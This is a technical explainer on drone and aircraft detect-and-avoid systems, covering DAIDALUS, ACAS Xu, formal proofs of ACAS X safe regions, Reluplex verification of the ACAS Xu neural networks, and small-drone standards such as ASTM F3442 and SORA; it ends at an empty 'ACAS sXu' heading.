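NASA developed DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) alongside DO-365, which includes it as a reference implementation. It is a rule-based program, and its calculations are open source. At each time step it does the following:

1. It takes the latest position and velocity of every aircraft and assumes that the intruders will fly straight on.
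2. It calculates whether and when each intruder will enter the alert volumes, and sets the alert level accordingly.
3. It tries the headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes that the drone could adopt, and marks those that would lose well clear as bands to avoid.
4. If every option would lose well clear, it shows *recovery bands*, the manoeuvres that would regain it soonest.

RTCA and EUROCAE standardised ACAS Xu in 2020, as DO-386 and ED-275 respectively. Like ACAS Xa, it uses tables computed by dynamic programming. The tables take up 5 gigabytes. The vertical and horizontal tables are separate, so the advice is not optimal in three dimensions. ACAS Xu produces its bands by using the table costs to estimate how each heading or vertical speed would increase the collision risk. It gives no separate warning alerts, which DO-365 allows because tests showed that its cautions and advisories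 together met the safety objectives.

*Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Davies and Wu, 2018) compared the two systems on seven of 250 encounters from a 2017 flight test in California. In the test, a Predator B drone carrying an early version of ACAS Xu flew scripted encounters with a small crewed aircraft. Davies and Wu then ran DAIDALUS on the recorded data.

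ACAS Xu gave its first cautions only about three seconds earlier than DAIDALUS on average. Its more urgent collision avoidance alerts came 10 to 15 seconds later than DAIDALUS's warnings, as expected, because they protect the much smaller NMAC volume. ACAS Xu's heading instructions to the pilot were consistent with DAIDALUS's guidance 87% of the time.

Each system also had a fault that the other did not. In six encounters the drone was about 300 feet above the intruder, and small errors in reported vertical speed made the intruder appear to be descending out of the 450-foot limit. DAIDALUS dropped its alert and then restored it, because it treated each measurement as exact. ACAS Xu allows for measurement error and kept its alert on. But in several encounters ACAS Xu marked every available heading as one to avoid without recommending any. In one, this lasted about 15 seconds, although DO-365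 requires a DAA system to offer the pilot a way out at all times except during an NMAC. In another encounter ACAS Xu advised a left turn of up to 42 degrees and then reversed to a right turn of 48 degrees.

This comparison shows when each system would have alerted, but it cannot show which would have kept the aircraft farther apart, because DAIDALUS never steered the drone. The pilot followed ACAS Xu's guidance in six of the seven encounters. Both systems have since changed. Version 2 of DAIDALUS, for example, can use estimates of sensor error.

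### ACAS Xu against model predictive control

Neither system is given the aircraft's intended routes. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared ACAS Xu with a controller that is. The controller used *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a whole manoeuvre, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new position. Each aircraft shared its next waypoint, and every second the controller planned turns for the next 120 seconds. It tried to follow the intended route with smooth turns while staying 1.8 nautical miles from other aircraft, though it could come closer at a penalty. If the pilot took 12 seconds to respond, the controller used the part of the plan meant for 12 seconds ahead, so that the turn would still suit the aircraft's position when it began.

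The test used the eight level encounters from the Stroeve and Kroon study and that study's results for ACAS Xu. Response delays ranged from 1 to 12 seconds in the fixed-delay runs, and one or both aircraft had the avoidance system.

| | ACAS Xu | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Lost well clear, fixed delays and perfect sensors | 12.5% | 0% |
| Lost well clear, random delays, sensor errors or both | 24.65% | 2.5% |
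| NMACs, fixed delays and perfect sensors | 2.08% | 0% |
| NMACs, random delays, sensor errors or both | 0.15% | 0% |
| Average extra distance flown, all conditions | 8.0 to 8.5 km | 2.2 km |

The 2.08% is one run out of 48. With MPC, some aircraft lost well clear (2.5%) even though no two came within 1.2 nautical miles, or about 7,300 feet, of each other. This can happen because DO-365's definition uses the *projected* miss distance, so two aircraft can lose well clear while heading towards each other and then turn away in good time.

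The results do not show that MPC is a better method than a precomputed table, because MPC was given the other aircraft's destination, which ACAS Xu was not, and was set to keep a separation well outside the boundary used to score it. Stroeve and Kroon's route planner also used shared intentions and did better still in the same encounters, which suggests that much of the improvement came from sharing intentions. The simulated pilot's early returns to course also affected ACAS Xu's figures. MPC needed about 300 seconds of computing on a laptop for each 600 seconds of flight, while ACAS Xu took a fraction of a second.

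Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, showed nine professional remote pilots videos of ACAS Xu's bands and of the route planner's guidance. Eight preferred the routes and one had no preference. Several objected to ACAS Xu's first turn, which took the drone away from the intruder and, in one encounter, eventually across its path, one nautical mile ahead. They would have turned the other way and passed behind it. The drone stayed well clear as DO-365 defines it, so a simulation scored against that definition would count the manoeuvre as a success. However, the pilots only watched videos and might have used the bands differently if they had been flying.

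### The European volume

EUROCAE's standard, ED-271, uses a different shape. If the intruder does not report having a collision avoidance system, the boundary is a spheroid (a flattened ball) that extends half a nautical mile (3,038 feet) horizontally and 500 feet vertically from its centre. If the intruder does report one, the standard uses the larger of these values and ICAO's values for collision avoidance equipment.

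Riedel describes the European volume as smaller than the American one, but neither contains the other. The ED-271 spheroid narrows towards the top, so an aircraft 3,000 feet to the side and 400 feet above is well clear under ED-271 but not under DO-365. An aircraft 480 feet directly overhead is well clear only under DO-365.

ED-271 applies to flights under instrument rules in airspace classes A to C, where controllers separate them from all other traffic. DO-365 also covers classes in which a drone may meet aircraft that no controller is handling. ED-271 includes both collision avoidance and remaining well clear, and it follows ICAO's guidance in using only caution-level alerts for remaining well clear.

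DO-365 and ED-271 also deal with TCAS alerts differently. DO-365 applies its large boundary to any en-route intruder that the drone detects from the intruder's transmissions, including a light aeroplane with a transponder but no TCAS. ED-271 enlarges its boundary only for intruders that report having collision avoidance equipment, and its time thresholds vary with altitude, like those of TCAS. At 8,000 feet its threshold is 25 seconds, compared with DO-365's single value of 35 seconds. Riedel notes that using a single value makes the algorithm simpler but may cause more nuisance alerts.

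These differences do not show which standard is safer. ED-271 sets no specific alert thresholds for remaining well clear, so a drone that meets it might begin to manoeuvre earlier or later than one that meets DO-365. A manufacturer that wanted one boundary for both markets would have to include every position that is too close under either standard.

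## 2015 to 2026: proofs about the avoidance logic and its neural network versions

Simulation tests only a sample of possible encounters, so a proof is needed to rule out a particular failure. From about 2015, researchers tried to produce such proofs for ACAS X and DAIDALUS, and for neural networks trained to imitate the ACAS Xu table. A proof's value depends on whether real flights meet its assumptions and whether it proves the property that matters.

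### Where an advisory is safe

No avoidance system can prevent every NMAC, because no advisory will help if two aircraft meet head-on at the same altitude and are already too close. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for *safe regions*, the positions from which a given advisory prevents an NMAC if the pilot follows it. The FAA sponsored the work, and the team collaborated with the ACAS X designers on a development version of ACAS Xa called run 13.

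The model assumes that ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no avoidance system. The ownship does not turn, and its pilot obeys the advisory after a set delay, accelerating vertically at at least a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot responds at once. After about three seconds the aircraft is climbing at the required 25 feet per second, and from then on it has gained 25t − 39 feet at t seconds after the advisory. An intruder at the same initial altitude approaches head-on at 600 feet per second. To avoid an NMAC, the aircraft must gain more than 100 feet before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally. Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds, in which the intruder covers about 3,330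 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts more than about 3,830 feet away. It is also safe from that distance if the pilot climbs harder than required, because the aircraft gains the height sooner.

The general condition for a climb advisory is that, at every time t from now on,

|r − r_v t| > 500 or h − h_n(t) < −100

Here r is the horizontal range in feet, r_v is the closing speed, h is the intruder's height relative to the ownship's starting altitude, and h_n(t) is the height the ownship gains if its pilot does the minimum required. The intruder must always be to one side of the NMAC cylinder or below it. If the pilot responds late, the model allows any vertical acceleration up to a third of gravity during the delay, and the condition must hold in the worst case.

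Jeannin and colleagues proved that no NMAC can occur in the model as long as every advisory meets this condition. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A computer cannot quickly check a condition on "every time t", so they derived a formula that divides the space into cases and needs only arithmetic, and proved it equivalent to the condition. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which describes how to derive the arithmetic formula automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses both the condition and the arithmetic formula to study how engineers can rewrite a model without losing its proof.

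### Checking the table against the proof

The team then compared the safe regions with the advisory at each of the 648.6 billion combinations of values for which run 13 stored scores. They counted a combination as a *counterexample* if its advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory would have met it. With a three-second pilot delay, about 15.2 billion combinations, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% included unsafe combinations for which no advisory met the condition.

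In one counterexample, the ownship was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it that was descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing slowly, at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would have passed through the same altitude about ten seconds before meeting horizontally. The table's advisory was "do not climb". The ownship would then have levelled off after gaining about 155 feet, and the two aircraft would have been only 67 feet apart vertically when they met horizontally. The team traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of the time until the aircraft met horizontally, and the designers began to improve that part of the system.

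Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were false alarms. The model assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defined a second condition, under which an advisory is *safeable* if a later one can still prevent an NMAC. This condition reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Checking the table took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

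The remaining cases were more worrying because no later advisory could be relied on to correct them. In one, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet above the ownship and descending faster. They were 1,500 feet apart horizontally and closing at 90 feet per second. The table advised the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest later advisory to descend, at 2,500 feet per minute, could not keep the ownship below the intruder for the seven seconds they would spend within 500 feet of each other horizontally. An immediate advisory to stop descending or climb would have been safe.

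Jeannin's team turned counterexamples into simulation tests and shared them with the designers. Some of the same behaviour had already appeared in simulations. In one case, an advisory not to climb put the aircraft on a collision course. The ACAS X team had found this case independently and was correcting it.

The theorem about safe regions is proved, but Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison with the table as a thorough test, not a verification. The comparison left out the interpolation that ACAS X performs in flight between stored combinations, where the advisory in the middle of a cell can differ from those at all its corners. It also left out the online costs that ACAS X adds for terrain, coordination and other needs. A proof of the complete system would have to cover both, even for an intruder that flies straight.

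*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removed the restriction to straight flight by modelling the encounter as a game in which the intruder chooses its own manoeuvres. A safe region must then protect the ownship against every manoeuvre the model allows.

### What NASA proved about DAIDALUS

DAIDALUS was easier to verify because its logic consists of formulas instead of billions of stored scores. NASA researchers wrote every algorithm in the mathematical language of the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover that checks each step of a human-guided proof. In *DAIDALUS*, Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues report that they proved the algorithms correct in PVS and then checked the software against those mathematical versions.

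"Correct" here means that an algorithm computes what its definition requires. One algorithm takes the positions and velocities of two aircraft and returns the period during which they will not be well clear. In the earlier head-on example, two aircraft at the same height close at 300 feet per second. They lose well clear at about 11,850 feet and regain it when they are 4,000 feet apart after passing each other. If they start 20,850 feet apart, the algorithm should return a period from 30 to about 83 seconds ahead. The proof shows that the algorithm returns the right period for any pair of positions and velocities, without testing each one.

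The proof assumes that the intruder will keep its current velocity and that the measurements are exact. It does not show whether 4,000 feet and 35 seconds are good thresholds. The dropped and restored alerts that Davies and Wu found are consistent with the proof, because DAIDALUS gave the answer its definition required for each set of measurements.

### Fitting the ACAS Xu table into old hardware

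The horizontal advisories of ACAS Xu made its tables much larger than those of ACAS Xa. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the horizontal table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores changed little reduced it to 120 million states with five scores each, or just over 2 gigabytes. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted the table to fit in less than 120 megabytes on existing equipment.

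Simpler compression methods did not shrink the table enough. Decision trees, which split the states into groups and store one set of scores per group, gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, even at nearly 100 megabytes. The team therefore trained a neural network to estimate the scores. Each unit in its hidden layers calculates a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and passes it through a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network had about 600,000 adjustable numbers, took up 2.4 megabytes, and gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states.

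A network could reproduce the table's scores accurately and still choose different advisories, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. A network trained the usual way, by minimising squared error, kept only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. The team then gave a heavier penalty to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and the share rose to between 90% and 94%.

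The network was also 50 times slower than looking up the table, which mattered because ACAS Xu may have to track up to 30 intruders and decide within a second. The team replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost and five previous advisories. Only one has to run for any given state, and this arrangement was slightly faster than looking up the table.

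In simulation, the first set of small networks had about 25% more NMACs than the table. One cause was a penalty that stops the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty creates a sudden jump in the scores, which the networks reproduced badly, so the team removed it from the training data and applied it to the networks' output instead. The other cause was the training method, which widened the gap between the best score and the rest and so made the networks less responsive to the online costs that designers use for tuning. The team then trained the networks on the advisories that the table would give with those costs included.

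These are the results from 10 million simulated encounters:

| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an NMAC | 0.000147 | 0.000185 | 0.000145 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Encounters where an alert stopped and restarted | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The final networks were about as safe as the table. The difference in NMACs, about 1,450 versus 1,470, is smaller than the sampling error. Julian and colleagues suggest that networks can sometimes do better than the table because their outputs vary smoothly between stored states, whereas the table system used the nearest stored state.

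The networks remained research prototypes. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues note that the published ACAS Xu standard uses lookup tables. Katz and colleagues mention neural networks in their 2025 review only as a compression method that recent research has explored.

### How Reluplex searches for a mistake

A 2% difference from the table amounts to about 2.4 million states, and one of them could be dangerous even if average results in simulation are good. The networks also accept any values between the stored states, where the table has no entry to compare with. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a program that could prove statements about all of these values at once. (Guy Katz, who led this work, is not the Katz who led the 2025 review.) They tested it on an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers containing 300 ReLUs in total, and five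 outputs.

The inputs are the distance to the intruder (ρ), its bearing (θ), its heading relative to the ownship (ψ), and the two aircraft's speeds (v_own and v_int). The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. In these networks, the selected option is the one with the lowest score.

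The third of their ten properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. In full, it covers every input for which

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians
- v_own ≥ 980 feet per second
- v_int ≥ 960 feet per second

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the property. Here, that input would have to lie within those limits and give "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any of the other four. If Reluplex finds one, engineers have an example of the fault, and if it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

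Everything in this search is a linear equation or inequality except the ReLUs. The *simplex* method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, cannot handle them directly. But each ReLU has only two modes, both linear. Its output equals its input when the input is zero or more, and is zero when the input is zero or less. A program could therefore try every combination of modes and solve a linear problem for each, but 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

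Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by first ignoring the rule that connects each ReLU's input to its output, then repairing violations as it finds them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two ReLUs, which receive x and −x. The network's output y is the sum of theirs. Suppose the question is whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1:

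1. The program starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5 to meet its lower limit.
2. The ReLUs' outputs must add up to y, so it raises the first one's output to 0.5.
3. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks its rule. The program raises its input to 0.5.
4. This makes x equal 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and gives 0, as it should.

The program has found an answer without choosing a mode for either ReLU. Some questions do require a choice. Suppose engineers want to prove that y is never 0.1 or more below x, for any x between −1 and 1. The program looks for a violation, y ≤ x − 0.1. If it ignores the ReLU rules, x = 1 and y = 0 looks like one. When repairs do not settle the matter, it *splits* on the first ReLU and examines each mode:

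- If x is zero or more, the first ReLU gives x. The second cannot give less than zero, so y is at least x, and there is no violation.
- If x is zero or less, a violation would need y to be −0.1 or lower. Neither ReLU can give a negative output, so this is impossible too.

Both branches fail, which proves the property. The program never had to split on the second ReLU.

In the ACAS Xu tests, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, which often leaves other ReLUs with only one possible mode. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The team also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

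Reluplex and five existing solvers had up to four hours for each of eight simpler questions about two of the networks. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic to save time, so rounding errors could in principle make a result wrong. The program regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

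### Which properties held

The properties ruled out needless turns, inconsistent advisories within a region, and strong turns when the aircraft would stay well separated vertically.

| | Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
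| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
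| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 6 |

The hours are totals for the networks on which the program reached an answer.

The two failures had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the team decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The logic is strongly biased towards repeating its previous advisory, so after a turn advisory it may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

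The team also tested whether small input changes could alter one network's advisory. Around three of five chosen points, no change up to the largest size tested altered it. Around the other two, only changes less than half that size were guaranteed not to alter it.

Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses all 45 to test a method for verifying a network again after engineers compress it. Its other test networks recognise handwritten digits and have 784 inputs, far more than the ACAS Xu networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and cites the ACAS Xu results as a reason to think it can work on real systems.

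### From one decision to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, and property 3 shows that proving one can establish little about the safety of a whole flight. Its two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. At the lowest speeds the property allows, a strong turn would move the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC is already unavoidable, even though the network's output satisfies the property. The aircraft also cross the 300-foot band that the property covers in about 0.15 seconds. ACAS Xu decides once a second, so in most such encounters the network would make no decision while the aircraft were in the band. Avoiding the NMAC depends on whether the network advised a turn 20 or 30 seconds earlier.

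*Closed-loop verification* deals with this by treating the network, the pilot and both aircraft as one system. It starts with a set of possible positions and velocities and finds every advisory the network could give for them. It then moves the whole set forward to the next decision and repeats. If none of the sets touches the NMAC cylinder, every flight in the model is safe. The exact sets soon become too complicated to calculate, so the software usually encloses them in larger, simpler shapes. The method still catches every collision in the model, but it can give a false alarm when an enclosing shape touches the cylinder and no actual flight does.

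Another approach finds a property of single decisions that is strong enough to guarantee the whole flight. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* sorts states into four groups:

- *Safeable*: the intruder will still be avoidable at the next step, whatever the system does now.
- *Critical*: it will still be avoidable if the system chooses a suitable action now.
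- *Unsafe*: no action now can guarantee that it will be.
- *Fail*: a collision is unavoidable or has happened.

The altitudes in the earlier dynamic programming example can be classified by hand. At each step, the relative altitude randomly moves up one, down one or not at all. A climb adds one and a descent subtracts one, and altitude 0 at time zero is a collision. Before time zero, altitude 0 is unsafe because a random move can cancel any manoeuvre. Altitudes 1 and 2 are critical because the aircraft must climb at 1 and must not descend at 2. From altitude 3 upwards every action is acceptable, and the same holds in reverse below zero. If the logic always chooses correctly at altitudes 1 and 2, the aircraft can never reach 0 from above, however long the encounter lasts. Checking those decisions is therefore enough to rule out a collision in any encounter that starts above 0.

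A logic can fail this check and still be optimal for its costs. With an advisory cost of 1 or 10, the computed logic passes in the last two steps. With a cost of 20, the optimal choice at altitude 1 with two steps to go is to wait, which leaves a 1 in 16 chance of collision. The proof requires that there be no chance of collision, while the optimisation accepts some risk to avoid an advisory. ACAS X makes the same trade, and Jeannin and colleagues report that its designers tolerated some of the counterexamples for this reason. Someone has to decide whether each counterexample is a fault or an accepted risk.

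Katz, Barrett and colleagues did not prove that following the networks' advisories would avoid collisions. They suggested combining Reluplex with the safe regions that Jeannin's team had derived for the table to prove this. Even then, the proof would cover only the failures named in it. Two drones in the livelock that Stroeve and colleagues found may never have an NMAC, so ruling out the livelock requires proving a separate property, that each drone eventually reaches its destination.

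### Were these the right ten properties?

The ten properties may have been chosen because they could be stated as linear limits on the inputs and outputs, the only kind Reluplex accepts. Most of them describe small boxes in the space of possible inputs. Only property 7 covers a network's whole input range, and it is the one for which Reluplex found no answer. Each of the other nine covers at most about 0.1%, and property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of its networks' range. Property 2 also shows that a requirement can be easy to write down and still be wrong.

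However, the size of a box is a poor guide to its importance, because dangerous encounters also occupy a small part of the input range. A network that reported "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead would be unacceptable however well it did elsewhere, so one failed property can be enough to reject it. Property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the table. The paper's main purpose was to show that a solver could handle networks of this size, and the properties were realistic enough for that.

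This defence justifies using the properties to find faults but not to approve a network. The most obvious specification for approval was the table, since the networks existed to reproduce it. Julian and colleagues could measure agreement at all 120 million states, but a network that matched the table perfectly would also copy its mistakes, and the ACAS Xa table had some. Safe regions are a better basis because they start from the NMAC that the system must prevent, but they are harder to use with a solver like Reluplex. The edges of Jeannin's regions are partly parabolas, because an aircraft that accelerates steadily follows a curve, so someone would first have to approximate them with straight lines without counting any unsafe state as safe.

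## 2018 to 2025: small drones and ACAS sXu

DO-365 and ACAS Xu suit drones that fly much as airliners do. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for its collision avoidance committee describe ACAS Xu as a system for aircraft that carry a transponder and ADS-B Out, fly in controlled airspace and receive air traffic control services. The delivery drone over the farm meets none of these conditions. US rules generally bar it from using ADS-B Out, no controller is handling it, and it flies at 300 feet, below DO-365's 400-foot floor.

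The thresholds and sensors for large drones would also suit small drones badly. For a drone flying at 300 feet, DO-365's vertical threshold of 450 feet would cover everything from the ground up to 750 feet. The radar that met the original standard weighs more than 50 pounds, and US rules define a small drone as one that weighs less than 55 pounds. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), a paper on camera-based avoidance, adds that existing logics give fairly simple advisories, but that small drones sharing busy airspace need a finer choice of manoeuvres.

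Two standards now cover avoidance systems for small drones. ASTM F3442, first published in 2020, lists the results that a system must achieve. RTCA DO-396, published in December 2022, specifies a particular system called ACAS sXu.

### A specification of results

ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), the second edition of F3442, applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots. It covers only their encounters with crewed aircraft, in airspace where such encounters are infrequent. The designer chooses the sensors, the alert times and the manoeuvres.

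The standard defines well clear as a cylinder that extends 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet above and below. An NMAC keeps its usual dimensions of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to ASTM, the well clear boundary is smaller than the one for large drones because small drones approach other aircraft more slowly and because an NMAC with a small drone is less likely to be a collision. The boundary has no time component because, as Riedel explains, time adds little when closing speeds are low.

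The system must then achieve these risk ratios or better:

| Intruder | NMAC risk ratio | Loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Has ADS-B Out | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Has only a transponder, or neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Of 100 encounters with the crop duster that would have ended in an NMAC without the system, up to 30 may still do so with it. To meet the second ratio, the drone must do some of its avoiding before it loses well clear. An aircraft with only a transponder counts as cooperative but falls under the looser limits, presumably because its replies do not include its position.

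ASTM based the ratios on the work of an ICAO panel on remotely piloted aircraft but applied them to a smaller well clear boundary, which less capable equipment can protect. ICAO's targets for airliner equipment also include 0.18. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) states that a system equivalent to TCAS must achieve a ratio of 0.18 against an intruder without an avoidance system and 0.04 against an intruder with one.

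Manufacturers must show that they meet the ratios in a statistically significant number of simulated encounters, and must support the simulations with physical tests. The encounters must represent the local traffic, including aircraft without transponders. This closes the gap in the earlier example, where a drone met its specification but could not detect the crop duster. However, under F3442, the authority might not require a drone to detect aircraft without ADS-B Out if the operator can demonstrate that encounters with them are extremely rare in the area. ASTM warns that crop dusters and helicopters may fly even in low-risk airspace and "may require special consideration".

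F3442 sets no firm limit on nuisance alerts, so a drone that turned away from every distant aircraft could satisfy the standard's ratios and still be useless for deliveries. The standard requires an alert before the drone loses well clear, and notes only that a system that alerts too early might be unacceptable to operators. DO-365, by contrast, prohibits alerts in its non-hazard zone. F3442 also recommends keeping false alarms, which birds or clutter can cause, below 10% of all tracks, a figure it describes as engineering judgement.

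The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), defines "infrequent" as an average of no more than one encounter with a crewed aircraft every four days. It also introduces a measure of collision risk between two drones but leaves the passing values to be set later. ASTM now presents the standard as a way for an applicant to show compliance with the duty to "see and avoid", if the national authority accepts it. ASTM does not intend regulators to cite F3442 in a Technical Standard Order, the kind of document that governs TCAS and ACAS Xa units.

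### How early the drone must detect an aircraft

F3442 does not specify a detection range, but the farm encounter gives a rough idea of the range needed to stay outside its well-clear boundary. The drone is hovering, and the crop duster is flying at 200 feet per second along a line that passes 300 feet to one side. Suppose the drone starts to move directly away from that line five seconds after detecting the crop duster, and immediately reaches 50 feet per second (about 30 knots). To stay 2,000 feet away, it must detect the crop duster at about 8,000 feet. If it detects the crop duster at 4,000 feet, the aircraft pass about 1,000 feet apart, which avoids an NMAC but not a loss of well clear.

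The drone could not stay well clear by climbing or descending either. The crop duster is at 250 feet, so to get 250 feet away vertically, the drone would have to land or climb above 500 feet, and the usual US limit for small drones is 400 feet.

Simulations for the FAA gave similar distances. ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the agency, simulated encounters between a Cessna 182 and a small drone on a collision course for its report *Small UAS Detect and Avoid Requirements* (2022). The team varied one property of the sensor or drone at a time. The sensor properties that mattered most were detection range and field of view, and the drone properties that mattered most were response time and speed. Shortening the response by a couple of seconds could help more than most improvements to the sensor.

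Drones with cameras regularly remained well clear only when the cameras could detect aircraft 7,000 to 8,000 feet away, about double the average range of cameras on the market. Radar needed a similar range but is hard for a small drone to carry, especially a multicopter. Microphones needed a range of 10,000 feet or more because sound takes about nine seconds to travel that far, and the crop duster would fly another 1,800 feet in that time.

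ASSURE concluded that many sensors on small drones were better suited to collision avoidance than to remaining well clear. It simulated only collision-course encounters and did not weight them by how often they occur, so the results indicate which properties matter but not what risk ratio a drone would achieve in real traffic.

### Performance set by the airspace

Europe and many other countries start from the risk of the operation. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method from a group of aviation authorities called the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS). It assigns each flight an *air risk class* (ARC), from ARC-a, where a meeting with a crewed aircraft is least likely, to ARC-d, where it is most likely. *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (2023) gives the initial classes. Away from airports, they include these:

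| Where the drone flies | Traffic rating | Initial class |
|---|---|---|
| Above 400 feet, controlled airspace | 5 | ARC-d |
| Above 400 feet, uncontrolled airspace | 3 | ARC-c |
| Below 400 feet, controlled airspace | 3 | ARC-c |
| Below 400 feet, uncontrolled airspace, urban | 2 | ARC-c |
| Below 400 feet, uncontrolled airspace, rural | 1 | ARC-b |

In any air risk class (ARC), an operator who keeps the drone in sight needs no other means of avoiding aircraft. Riedel explains that flights beyond sight require a DAA system in ARC-b and above, and that the required performance rises with the class. In ARC-b and ARC-c, people can detect the other aircraft if they meet the same requirements. The requirements in ARC-d are about as strict as those for certified drones.

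F3442 borrows SORA's classes but uses them differently. Its risk ratios are the same in low-risk and medium-risk airspace, and only the permitted failure rates change. ASTM derived these partly from SORA:

| | Low-risk airspace (Class 1) | Medium-risk airspace (Class 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Less than 1 per 100 flight hours | Less than 1 per 1,000 |
| Hazardously misleading information | Less than 1 per 1,000 flight hours | Less than 1 per 10,000 |

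A drone flying over a town must meet the same standard for avoiding aircraft as one flying over a farm, but its equipment may fail only a tenth as often.

The two methods also treat failures differently, since JARUS's ratios cover the total system, including failures, while ASTM's apply only when everything works. Suppose a system has a ratio of 0.30 when working and fails once every 100 flight hours. If each failure lasts one hour, the drone has no protection for 1% of the time, and the total ratio is 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01, or about 0.31. If each failure goes unnoticed for 20 flight hours, the total is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.44. Limiting how often failures begin is therefore not enough, so F3442 also requires the system to detect them and to notify the pilot when the pilot needs to act.

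SORA's lowest rating in the table is for rural airspace below 400 feet, where crop dusters also work. The rating is reasonable as an average over the countryside and the year but would be wrong for this farm on a spraying day. In both methods, a local assessment can replace the general class, provided someone knows about the spraying.

### ACAS sXu

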